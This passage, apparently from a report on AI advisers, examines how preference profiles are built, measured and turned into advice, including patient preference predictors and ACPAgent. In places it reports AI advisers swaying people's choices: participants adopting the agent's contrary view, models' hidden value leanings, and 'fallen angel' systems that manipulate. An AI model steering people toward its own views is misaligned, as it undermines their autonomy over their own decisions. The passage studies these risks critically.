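The ratio can make a poor profile look good. If Ana answered every two-option question by tossing a coin, she would repeat half her answers. A profile that guessed at random would also predict half of them, so its relative accuracy would be 1. Subtracting 50%, the accuracy of guessing, from both figures helps. In the first example, this gives (68 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.60, compared with 0.85 without the subtraction.

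Relative accuracy can exceed 1. In one of the kidney studies, people facing controversial pairs gave their usual answer about 86% of the time but repeated an earlier answer only about 76% of the time. A profile that always predicted the usual answer would be right about 86% of the time, so its relative accuracy would be 0.86/0.76, or about 1.13. It would predict the person's answers better than their own earlier answers do because it leaves out their random variation. A high ratio doesn't show that the answers were sound, since people can misunderstand a question the same way twice.

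### What a mistake costs

The first two measures count every wrong prediction equally. Suppose one profile mispredicts two of Ana's ten choices, and the options in each differed by 0.01 in utility. Another profile mispredicts one choice, in which the options differed by 0.30. The second profile is more accurate (90% against 80%), but Ana would lose 0.30 in utility by acting on its predictions, compared with a total of 0.02 for the first.

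Regret measures this loss, but calculating it requires knowing the person's true utility function. Researchers therefore invent people whose utility functions they know, such as the simulated investors in the tests of GUIDE. These tests show whether a program can recover the weights the researchers chose, but not whether their list of attributes was complete. If the simulated Ana's utility function omits her choir, she loses nothing when the program ignores choirs, whereas the real Ana would lose her closest friends. Basing simulated people on real choices, as in the cancer study, makes their trade-offs more realistic but still leaves out whatever the original questions omitted.

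### What the person thinks of the profile

Endorsement means that Ana reads the profile, thinks about it and accepts that it is right for her. Her review can expose mistakes that testing the profile's predictions would miss, such as the program's claim that she visits her parent out of duty. A profile with the wrong motive could still predict all her visits correctly.

People too easily accept descriptions of themselves that would suit almost anyone, such as "You value your family but also need your independence." A developer could test for this by showing Ana her own profile next to those of two strangers with similar jobs and families. If she can't tell which is hers, her approval of it is weak evidence that it fits her.

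People who help write their own profile may trust it too much, a risk raised in the subtitle of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026). In the study, people helped develop an AI agent to represent their preferences in energy decisions, such as selling spare solar power. At the end of the interview, the researcher asked each person how well the agent represented them. The person and the agent were then to answer the same survey questions separately. Comparing the two results would show whether someone trusts the agent too much, for example by calling it an excellent likeness when it gets half their answers wrong.

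Ana wants advice that leads to a decision she will be glad she made, and later satisfaction comes closest to measuring that. But satisfaction depends partly on luck. If the new firm has an 80% chance of lasting five years, one in five people who sensibly take such a job will see the firm close within that time. Ana also can't compare her life with the one she didn't choose, and since people tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, she might be content either way.

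Researchers can reduce these problems by randomly assigning people to receive either advice based on their profiles or no such advice, then comparing the groups. Luck should affect both groups about equally. The British trial described at the start was randomised and found no improvement in well-being, but it tested ordinary conversations with GPT-4o, which did not build careful profiles.

### Judgments that withstand counter-arguments

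Ana's approval of a profile would be better evidence that it fits her if she had heard the best case against it. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) builds this idea into its definition of a person's deliberated judgments, which are roughly the claims she would consider well-grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account. The idea owes much to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit together.

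Suppose the claim is that Ana should stay, and consider three arguments:

- s₁: "If I stay, I can see my parent every few days."
- s₂: "I could see my parent almost as often by working from home for half of each month."
- s₃: "The new firm never lets anyone do that."

The first argument supports the claim, meaning that Ana thinks she should accept the claim if the argument holds. The system then shows her two arguments and asks whether one makes the other ineffective, which Cailloux and Meinard call trumping. She may say that s₂ trumps s₁, then change her mind after hearing s₃. Only her opinion counts, even if a logician would judge the arguments differently.

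Her answer depends on what Cailloux and Meinard call her perspective, which includes the arguments she has in mind and things like her mood. A single "yes" therefore shows only that s₂ trumps s₁ in at least one perspective, written s₂ ▷∃ s₁. If she says "yes" on Monday and "no" on Friday, her attitude to the two arguments isn't stable. A stable attitude, written s₂ ▷∀ s₁, requires s₂ to trump s₁ in every perspective she could have.

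An argument is decisive if no other argument trumps it in any perspective. If a decisive argument supports staying, that judgment is Ana's own in a stronger sense than an answer she gave on one occasion. s₁ isn't decisive, because s₂ trumped it at least once. But "I would never forgive myself if my parent died while I was away" might be decisive, if nothing anyone says makes it ineffective in her eyes.

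A developer can test a profile against this definition. A system that has recorded "staying is right for Ana" can present counter-arguments to her, and if she accepts one, the argument for staying was not decisive. But even if she rejects every counter-argument the system presents, that does not prove the argument was decisive, because an adviser knows only some of the arguments the definition covers. It covers all those available around the time of the decision or, on a more demanding reading, all that anyone could ever raise.

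A judgment could pass the test too easily in two ways. Someone stubborn enough to reject every counter-argument would have deliberated judgments about everything, and a program biased toward Ana staying could give weak arguments against staying and strong ones against moving. A developer could guard against this bias by taking the arguments from people who made each choice and regretted it. There may also be no decisive argument for either option, as one would expect if moving and staying are on a par. In that case, the test would find no judgment because none exists.

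### Digital copies of real people

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model that has enough information about one person to answer in that person's place. Park and colleagues' models of about 1,000 Americans were an early large example. A twin can seem accurate even if it has learned nothing about what distinguishes that person from anyone else. Suppose Ana and many other people rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree):

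| Statement | Average answer | Ana's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't mind a long commute" | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| "I would move abroad for work" | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| "I like to see my family often" | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| "I want interesting work" | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The correlation between the average answers and Ana's is 0.8, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A program that gave the average answer to every question would therefore look like a good twin of Ana. A fairer test would be whether the twin can predict the last column, where this program would predict four zeros.

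*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) addresses this problem, arguing that giving language models richer descriptions of people does not produce faithful copies of individuals. It classifies 77 papers since January 2023 on using language models as stand-ins for people: 52 support the idea with experiments, nine support it without experiments and 16 are critical. The classification also separates three kinds of test, which check whether a model matches group averages, whether it matches the spread of answers across a population, and whether it predicts several answers by the same person. A model could pass the first two and still not predict Ana's answers well enough to be useful for advising her.

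Language models can also fail to use individual information when they have it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's own choices between kidney patients and asked them to predict further choices. The examples led to little or no consistent improvement. A simple neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82.4% of that person's further choices, or 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. The 20 choices evidently contained enough information about each person, but the language models made little use of it. Similarly, in Blair and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, networks trained on people's labels did better than a language model that had read their explanations. But in the kidney study, the new choices had the same structure as the examples, and the network couldn't have predicted a different kind of decision, such as whether the same person would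 move to another city.

### Patients who can no longer speak

Whether a profile fits matters most when the person can't correct it. A patient in a coma can't say whether she wants to stay on a ventilator. The bioethicist David Wendler told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that, by some estimates, someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. He estimates that only about 20% of people have named someone to decide for them. For the others, doctors usually turn to the next of kin. Ethicists call whoever decides a surrogate. Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen.

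Surrogates are often wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives, citing a 2006 publication by Shalowitz and colleagues. If each question has two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, so 68% is better than guessing but still means that nearly one prediction in three is wrong. Some advocates of AI predictors put surrogates' accuracy even lower, near chance.

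Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys of similar people to predict what a patient would want. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient, because it would rest on other people's values. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model further trained on material from the individual patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and interviews. Nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. Other researchers, including P4 critics Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, built a similar predictor with somewhat different machine-learning methods. It was up to 70.6% accurate on average, which they describe as on par with or better than typical surrogates. The difference from the 68% figure for surrogates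 is small, and the two figures come from different patients and questions.

These predictors are hard to test on the patients who need them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give four reasons. There may be no record of what the patient wanted. She can't confirm a prediction now, and she can't later if she dies. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. Researchers therefore mostly can't test a predictor by the patient's endorsement or later satisfaction, and have to rely on how well it predicts choices.

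The usual method is to describe hypothetical medical situations to people who can still decide, ask what they would want, and compare their answers with the predictions of a surrogate and a program. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing their capacity to decide. Researchers could compare predictions from older data with what these patients say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. They acknowledge that neither method solves the underlying problem, which is that a healthy person who imagines paralysis may want something different once paralysed.

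In August 2026, researchers reported that an agent trained on dilemmas was 81.7% accurate in a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. That is well above 68%, but with so few patients the result depends heavily on who took part. If the agent's accuracy typically varied by about 15 percentage points between patients, the average for all such patients could plausibly be between about 72% and 91%. Asking each patient more questions would not narrow this range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of patients. The fairest comparison is with the 12 surrogates' accuracy on the same questions, since the 68% figure comes from other people facing other choices.

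An accuracy percentage also doesn't show which mistakes a predictor makes. Ahmad argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is worse than wrongly attempting it, because doctors and relatives can still review a wrong attempt. Suppose two predictors each make 20 mistakes in 100 cases, so both are 80% accurate. The first wrongly withholds resuscitation from 5 patients and wrongly attempts it on 15, while the second wrongly withholds it from 15 and wrongly attempts it on 5. If wrongly withholding it counts as five times as bad, the first predictor has a harm score of 5 × 5 + 15 = 40 and the second has a score of 15 × 5 + 5 = 80. But the five-to-one ratio is a value judgment, and a patient who dreads surviving on machines might choose a very different one, so a good profile would include the patient's own ratio.

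Patients' wishes also change as an illness progresses. Ahmad warns of the "frozen self", an outdated set of values that a system presents as current. A predictor that does well on choices from the year its data were collected could be wrong about the same patient five years later, so researchers should test it on later choices too.

In some traditions, the patient's preference does not settle the decision. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) explains that in Islamic end-of-life ethics, the guardian asks what Islamic law requires and what serves the patient's welfare. The physician has independent duties, and complex cases also require a jurist. Even a perfect prediction of the patient's preferences would not answer the guardian's question. A patient's wish that her family follow this procedure could still be relevant, but a system would have to ask her about the procedure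 as well as about treatments.

### Fifteen people train a proxy

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people train such a predictor for themselves. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 or over used ACPAgent, a prototype based on GPT-4o, to prepare for decisions about resuscitation. Most had experienced life-limiting illness, their own or that of someone close to them. Six could not name a person they would trust to decide for them.

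Participants entered their preferences and then went through five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. In each one, they said whether they would want resuscitation and discussed the decision with the agent. Participants and the agent agreed on 86.7% of decisions, which would be 65 of 75.

Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warned in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating the 86.7% agreement rate as a measure of success. High agreement could mean that the agent had captured people's values, but also that people went along with it or that the model was agreeable. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its view. If the 86.7% includes these cases, the agent agreed with people's first choices only about 75% of the time.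 One participant said that the agent had given her words for what she was feeling. Choo pointed out that a system that supplies the words also shapes them, and that a person may take on a new position along with the words.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, cites the 86.7% as an early result for a planned "patient co-pilot" without this warning. The workshops are weak evidence of accuracy because they were designed to explore what role people would want such an agent to have. Answers ranged from a teaching aid to a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. In a stronger test, participants would record their choices before seeing the agent's, then answer the same questions a few weeks later without it. If they still held the agent's view, their agreement would at least have lasted beyond the conversation.

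### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that P4s would not be worth using even if they were more accurate. A P4 is meant to predict what a patient would have chosen, using evidence about that patient instead of about similar people. Marchegiani argues that this is possible only if the patient's messages and records contain something relevant to the decision, in which case doctors and relatives would do better to read them directly. If they contain nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns from its general training, which the P4 was supposed to avoid.

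Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. There are three possibilities:

- **Alice left clear evidence.** A month before the crash, she told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. The P4 predicts that she would refuse life support. The message itself shows this too, along with the date, the friend's name and the long, serious conversation around it. Training a model on the message discards those details.
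- **Alice left no evidence.** The P4 still produces an answer, and it sounds as authoritative as before. Her family can't tell that it is a guess, especially if it imitates her way of writing.
- **The evidence conflicts.** For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support, and she often said that she agreed. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend but hid them from her family. The P4 will probably repeat the view that appears most often, which may no longer be hers.

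Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search everything the patient had written and quote the relevant passages, sorted into those for and against the treatment, each with its date and a link to the source. The family and doctors would then weigh them. She accepts that this exposes more private information, including other people's, and that a family might be left with evidence on both sides and no answer. The search could also miss relevant passages.

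Earp and colleagues answer earlier critics who made parts of Marchegiani's argument, though not Marchegiani herself, since *Neuroethics* accepted their paper two months before *Bioethics* accepted hers. They regard the worry that a model will fall back on majority views as a technical problem. They say that how strongly a model reflects the patient's own data depends on how developers train it, and that only experiments can show how well this works. They also think a model could cite its evidence, for example a 1990 email in which a patient said he would never want to live in the state his friend's father was in. Marchegiani doubts this, because once training has spread the patient's data through the model's parameters, nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a particular message.

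They reply more generally that critics hold the P4 to a standard that no surrogate meets. Relatives also rely on incomplete memories and are often wrong, and some patients have no relative or friend to ask. An imperfect predictor could still help if it is better than the alternatives and people use it alongside other evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it is less effective against Marchegiani, whose retriever is also an alternative to current practice and might help relatives more than a prediction would.

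The two sides also disagree about what Park and colleagues' interviews show. Earp and colleagues cite the result of about 85% as a sign that language models can infer preferences. Marchegiani answers that those models were given the whole interview as input, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of messages through training, which would almost certainly make it less accurate. She treats the figure as the share of answers the models got right, but it is relative to people's own consistency. The actual share must therefore have been lower, which strengthens her point.

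The weaker part of her dilemma is its assumption that only a relevant statement can count as evidence about the individual. The kidney study suggests that a pattern in someone's choices can count too. None of a person's 20 choices stated what they would do in the next case, yet a network trained only on those choices predicted most of their other choices. A relative who read through the same 20 might not have seen the pattern. But the participants had answered questions designed to reveal their trade-offs, and years of emails and takeaway orders may never do that. The result therefore supports asking patients about dilemmas in advance more than training a model on their old messages.

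Researchers could settle part of the dispute by asking people who can still make their own medical decisions what treatment they would want, then having their relatives predict the answers using a retriever, a P4, both or neither. Neither Marchegiani nor Earp and colleagues report such a comparison.

Earp and colleagues take up a suggestion from two other ethicists, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, that avoids much of the problem. A P4 could draft a person's advance directive, which states what treatment they want if they later can't decide, while they can still correct it. Ana's parent could do this now. The system would ask about a few medical dilemmas, predict the answers to others, and show each prediction only after the parent had answered. Each mismatch would be a chance to find out whether the prediction was wrong or the parent wanted to reconsider. If Ana later had to decide,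 she would have her parent's own answers to these questions and some idea of how far to trust the predictions for the rest.

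## Turning a profile into advice

Ana's profile now holds two plausible sets of weights, a firm rule about distance and several beliefs she can't check. A system can get from there to advice in five steps:

1. Remove every option that breaks a firm rule.
2. Work out which of the remaining options is best under each plausible set of weights.
3. Find out what would change the result.
4. If the result depends on something Ana can answer, ask her.
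5. Recommend an option, or explain why the choice is still open.

Suppose she has four options: moving, staying, taking the new job but working from home for half of each month, and taking a permanent government post four hours away. She won't live more than three hours from her parent, so the system removes the government post.

For the others, it includes the risk that the new firm fails. A full move would then leave her with the dull, badly paid work in the distant city assumed earlier. If she had been working partly from home, suppose she would find a dull local job at €40,000 and see her parent 18 days a month. That outcome has a utility of 0.50 with the even weights (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) and 0.43 with the income-heavy ones (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). At her own estimate of an 80% chance that the firm lasts, working from home gets 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.644 with the even weights. The full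 results are:

| | Even weights | Income-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.516 | 0.574 |
| Staying | 0.620 | 0.570 |
| Working from home for half the month | 0.644 | 0.630 |

Working from home is best with both sets of weights, so the system doesn't need to know which set is hers. It should still tell her what she gives up by following her rule. If the government post pays €80,000, leaves her two days a month with her parent and scores 0.7 on interest, it would get 0.67 with the income-heavy weights, 0.04 more than working from home. That difference is equivalent to about €4,000 a year. She may think being near her parent is worth that much.

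The third step is to look for what could change the result. With the even weights, working from home beats staying as long as the firm's chance of lasting is above 67%. (A full move needed 79% even with the income-heavy weights.) The choir could more easily change the result. Suppose living near her friends gets a weight of 0.1, as before, and being away two weeks a month would make her miss half the practices. Staying then wins with the even weights, by 0.658 to 0.640, and working from home wins with the income-heavy ones, by 0.627 to 0.613.

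The system should now ask whether she could be away for half of every week instead of two weeks in a row. This is a better question than the obvious one, which is how much income matters compared with family time. If choir practice is on Thursdays and she can always be home by then, she keeps the choir, and working from home is again best with both sets of weights.

### What the advice might look like

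The advice should separate what the system looked up from what Ana said she wants and from what nobody can know yet, so that she can see how to correct each part:

> I recommend asking the firm for €65,000 and permission to work from home for half of each week, including Thursdays. If it agrees, I recommend taking the job, and if it doesn't, staying where you are. The checked facts are that the train takes 2 hours 50 minutes, the new job pays €75,000 without home working, your present job pays €50,000, and your choir meets on Thursdays. Income and time with your parent matter about equally to you, income perhaps slightly more. You won't live more than three hours away, and you would miss your friends in the choir. Nobody can check yet whether the firm will last five years. You think the chance is 80%, and the recommendation holds if it is above 67%. At your friend's 60%, it would be a close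 call between this job and staying. Two of your answers conflict. You said you would take the job if your sister moved back, but with the weights for that case, staying still beats a full move because you would lose your choir friends. Which should change, the weights or the statement?

If Ana disputes the train time, the system should check the timetable again, but if she says the choir matters less to her than it assumed, it should take her word for it and recalculate.

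### When to act, ask or relax a requirement

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, state the rule behind these steps formally. Let Γ(w) be the set of best options under weights w. The system takes the options that belong to this set for every w the person might have:

R = ∩ Γ(w), over all plausible w

If R contains an option, the system should act on it. If every set of weights has a best option but no option is best under all of them, the system should ask about the preference that determines which option is best. If no option meets the person's requirements, questions about preferences can't help. Of the changes to the requirements that she would permit, the system should then propose the one she would mind least.

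Suppose Ana insists on €70,000 a year and 14 days a month with her parent. No option offers both. She could accept €5,000 less and work from home, or accept ten fewer days and move. At the lowest rate worked out earlier, ten days are worth €15,000 to her, so the system should suggest lowering her salary requirement.

The rule depends only on which option comes first, not on the margin. If Ana had to choose between a full move and staying, and the choir didn't matter to her, a system following the rule would ask about her weights, since each option wins once in the table. But moving wins by only 0.004 in one case and loses by 0.104 in the other. A system that also considered regret could recommend staying without asking, because she would lose at most about €400 a year.

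Li and colleagues tested whether language models follow the rule, using 4,320 paired puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. Both puzzles in a pair had the same kind of gap, such as a missing preference, but the gap mattered in only one of them. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of puzzles and got both puzzles in a pair right 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on puzzles that already gave enough information to act, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

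Better instructions helped. On half of the puzzles, the researchers also tried spelling out what each response had to contain, and then asking for evidence as well, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows how often the models chose the right kind of response:

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
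| Required content spelled out | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Evidence required too | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

A developer could likewise have a model fill in a table of Ana's options under each set of weights before deciding whether to ask her anything. Reminding the models that they could ask a question or relax a requirement made little further difference.

In the PrefDisco test described earlier, models asked too few questions. That is compatible with the puzzle result because the PrefDisco models had to realise during a conversation that they were missing something, whereas in the puzzles the gap was obvious and the difficulty was to see that it didn't matter. Each puzzle also had only one kind of gap and an answer that a computer could verify. Ana's case combines uncertain weights, an uncertain firm and an attribute nobody had listed.

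### Whether stated values change the recommendation

A model can mention Ana's values in every paragraph and still recommend what it would have recommended to anyone. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, looked for this in medical advice. Four models received two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case came with one of 12 patient statements, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or with no stated preferences. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. Basu measured

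sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

where 4 is the largest possible change. The averages ran from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the scale. (The paper also calls this 3% to 7% of the maximum, which contradicts its own index; the index implies 13% to 27%.) All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, so an acknowledgement doesn't show how much those values affected the advice.

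When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 also averaged higher (3.5) than Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro (both 2.0). This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models. The advice a patient gets could therefore depend more on which model the clinic uses than on what she tells it.

A small change can be reasonable or unavoidable. Ana's recommendation stays the same under both sets of weights because one option is best either way, and one treatment may likewise be best for patients with different values. A model that starts at 2 can also lower its rating by only one point, so its sensitivity can't exceed 0.25 for patients who want gentler care. The direction of the change is more revealing. For the eight statements that clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, but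 Gemini's did so only 62.5% of the time.

Basu then tested six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions. Making the model list the patient's values before reasoning slightly lowered its sensitivity, from 0.167 to 0.146, while making it score each treatment on several criteria raised it to 0.229. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the study is a pilot that used two cases, ran each prompt once and had models rate their own recommendations. But the pattern fits the puzzle results, where models also did better when they had to work through the options.

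### What a model may add unasked

If Ana's stated values have only a modest effect on the advice, the model's own leanings may account for part of the rest. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit advice forums. One, similar to Ana's, was whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The researchers used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option (fulfilment and stability, in that case) and grouped the 2,288 resulting values under four headings. They then required three models to pick an option in every dilemma, without explaining why.

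For any two headings i and j, Chen and colleagues calculated

winning rate = times the model chose i over j / dilemmas in which i and j conflicted

and averaged this over the three possible opponents. Benevolence and connection had the lowest average with every model. Exploration and growth beat it overall, and also among the career dilemmas taken separately. Ana's choice sets a parent and friends against pay and more interesting work, so a leaning like this would push her towards moving. It would also push other people the same way, and Chen and colleagues worry that advice from a few models could make people's choices more alike.

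The study has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so it doesn't show that the models give relationships less weight than people do. The models might often favor other values over connection because people who post about a friendship are often wondering whether to leave a bad one. The test also assigned only one value to each option, and the three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer the newest.

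A developer can check for a leaning by giving the model Ana's options without her profile, as Basu did with the patients. If the model recommends moving, the developer knows it leans toward moving when her profile doesn't settle the choice.

### Steering among trade-offs in conversation

Another precaution is to let ordinary software choose the option and use the language model only to interpret what the person asks for. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes such a program, built at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The name refers to Pareto-efficient options, those for which no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

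The user makes a request in plain language. The language model translates it into an instruction for the solver, the software that searches for the best option. The instruction can be a set of weights, a target, an order of priority or a limit. The program then shows the solver's answer, explains how it translated the request, and waits for a reaction. In one sample conversation about delivery costs and times, it went as follows:

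| Request | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance both goals equally | Equal weights | €9,000, 36 minutes |
| Get the time down to around 30 minutes | A target of 30 minutes | €25,000, 34 minutes |
| Something in between, since the cost rose too much | Equal weights, within limits set by the first two results | €14,000, 35 minutes |

Ana could look for jobs this way. She might say, "More time with my parent, but not much less pay," look at the result and ask for something in between. She would judge actual salaries and days instead of weights, and find out what is available while still working out what she wants.

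The method for turning a profile into advice matters because a weighted sum can't select every efficient option. Suppose one job scores 1 on income and 0 on family time, another has the reverse scores, and a third scores 0.4 on both. The third is efficient because neither of the others matches it on both measures, but it never has the highest weighted sum, since one of the others always gets at least 0.5. Someone who needs a little of each might still want the third job, and would find it by setting a minimum for both.

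Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a language model playing the user. The model could get each option's score from a hidden value function but couldn't see the function. The simulated user looked at five to seven options on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with two older methods, but the final choices were less consistently good. When the value function was not a simple weighted sum, ParetoChat ended further from the best option, on average, than either older method on all four kinds of problem. Longer sessions helped. On problems with three goals and a weighted-sum value function, ParetoChat found the best option in 9 of 30 runs when the simulated user was told to keep going for at least 15 rounds, compared with 1 of 30 without that instruction.

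The program also mistranslated some requests when Ceyhan used it on real courier assignments. It could treat similar requests differently. For example, it turned "Now minimize delivery delay" into a strict order of priority, but "Now minimize pickup duration" into weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, which still gave the other goals some influence. A language model's biases could also affect the translation, such as how it interprets "balanced". Because the program shows its translation, the user at least has a chance to correct it.

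### How far an adviser should go

ParetoChat answers the requests it gets and can't redefine the problem. Forethought's April 2026 note, by contrast, contains draft instructions for AI advisers to question how the person has framed the decision, particularly if it seems to have only two options. Under these instructions, advisers should also ask, when the stakes are high, whether the person ought to decide quickly, alone and with the current information. They may raise considerations the person has missed, including effects on other people, as long as they do so openly, with words like "One thing that I'll flag separately." If they disagree, they should say so and then help anyway, because the decision belongs to the person.

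The note's career example is a product manager at a bank who wants to do something else and asks for options. In the note's ideal reply, the AI lists several, asks why the manager wants to leave, and mentions more meaningful work as one possible reason. When Forethought gave its test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the models often went straight into detailed analysis, even when they lacked the context to make it useful.

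Ana's case shows why an adviser should do this. She asked whether to move or stay, but the best option was neither. Keeping to her question wouldn't have been neutral, because the firm's offer had determined which options she asked about. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) adds that people often choose badly because they lack time, information or perspective. It imagines systems that warn people when they are about to do something they could seriously regret, and help them work out what they would endorse.

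One objection is that an adviser can't mention everything, and what it chooses to mention reflects its values or its developer's. Forethought's draft tells the AI that it has its own view of what is good for the user and society, but Ana didn't ask for that view. If she never mentions her pension, she may have forgotten it, or she may have decided years ago not to plan her life around it. The philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a further risk, which he calls the interference problem. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so if a system tells Ana that she secretly longs for a career, she may believe it and then act in ways that make it true. Labelling a point as the adviser's own may not prevent this, since warnings had little effect in the experiments on slanted assistants.

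Forethought accepts some of this. In its note, it warns that such behaviour could seem preachy, and tells the AI to hold back if the user would find a point irrelevant or driven by an agenda. Forethought also suggests asking whether the user would thank the adviser for a new framing, now or in hindsight. But such thanks, like any approval given afterwards, could result from the adviser's influence. *Design Sketches* itself warns of "fallen angels", which are similar to the helpful systems it describes but constrain or manipulate people's choices.

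Much of the disagreement goes away if the system has to name the part of Ana's profile that a new point serves. Working from home could give her both the income and the time with her parent that she wants, so the system should suggest it unprompted. For the same reason, it should ask whether she has talked to her parent about the job. Telling her that she could do more good in another profession serves nothing she has said she cares about, but the system could ask once whether such things matter to her and drop the subject if they don't. If her choice would seriously harm somebody else, though, an adviser has a reason to speak up that doesn't depend on her profile.

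### Present values or earlier ones

Checking a suggestion against Ana's profile assumes that the profile is still right. Suppose she once told the system that she wanted interesting work and wished she would stop turning things down out of fear of change. The evening before she has to answer the firm, she says that interesting work doesn't matter to her. The system then has to decide which values to follow, which Lang calls the anchoring problem. It could adopt whatever values she now reports, which he calls chasing the horizon, but this may help her give in to a passing fear. It could also keep to the values she started with, which he calls dropping anchor, but she may have outgrown them.

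Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of the person, one as she is and one as she would like to be, and gives advice that would bring the first closer to the second. If she rejects what it says about her, there are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What Ana might say | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The profile was wrong | "I never cared about that." | Correct it |
| Her values have changed | "I no longer care about that." | Update it |
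| She still holds the value but finds it hard to live by, or misjudges herself | Either of these | Point out the mismatch and ask about it |

The system can't identify the third case from her words alone. Lang proposes that the adviser and the person reason together. The system asks what changed and how she felt when she read its advice, and she can ask why it doubts her. The more sudden, large and unexplained the change, the more explanation the system may ask for. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests that she still holds the old value, while feeling distant from that value suggests that she has moved on. Neither sign is reliable. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery, but the conviction he betrays is the one he should give up. If the conversation doesn't settle the question, the system leaves the profile unchanged and waits for more evidence.

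Nobody has tested this proposal, and it favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Ana might have changed for reasons she can't put into words, and it would be odd for a program to require a satisfactory explanation before accepting what she says about her own values. Someone whom a program had talked into new values, however, could explain the change fluently. The conversation is also impossible with patients who can no longer speak.

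The system can often avoid deciding whether Ana's old or new values are the real ones by treating them as two plausible profiles and applying the rule from the puzzles. If interest's weight drops to zero and the even weights become 0.5 each for income and family time, working from home still beats staying, by 0.67 to 0.65. It also wins if the income-heavy weights change in the same way, so the system can recommend it. The system needs Lang's conversation only when the two profiles lead to different advice.

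### Easy, hard and transformative choices

Sometimes asking more questions won't identify a best option. Villiger divides choices into three kinds by the reason for this. In an easy choice, the person could in principle rank the options by expected utility, however long that took. AI helps by finding options and outcomes she didn't know about and by improving her probability estimates. It also saves time, because searching for another job is worthwhile only while the expected improvement outweighs the time and effort of looking, and a good shortlist lets her stop sooner. On the figures used so far, Ana's choice is easy in this sense once she can work from home.

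Now suppose the firm refuses to let her but is certain to last, and leave the choir aside. Moving ranks higher with one set of weights and staying ranks higher with the other, and Ana finds both sets equally reasonable. Her options may then be on a par, which Villiger thinks makes the choice hard. Drawing on Chang, he says she can respond in two ways. She can drift, taking one option without standing behind it, and a coin would be as useful as an AI for that. Or she can commit, by making some feature of one option her own reason for choosing it. For example, she might decide that she wants to be the kind of person who is there when a parent grows old.

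AI can help a person commit to an option in a hard choice, either by asking questions that lead her to a reason or by writing something in which she recognises one. Villiger thinks a reason written by a model can be her own if she examines and adopts it. If she simply does what the model tells her, she has no reason of her own. A worse mistake is to treat a hard choice as an easy one and declare one option best, because she then never learns that the decision was up to her. He suggests that a system look for signs of a hard choice: the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and her past behaviour fits several explanations equally well.

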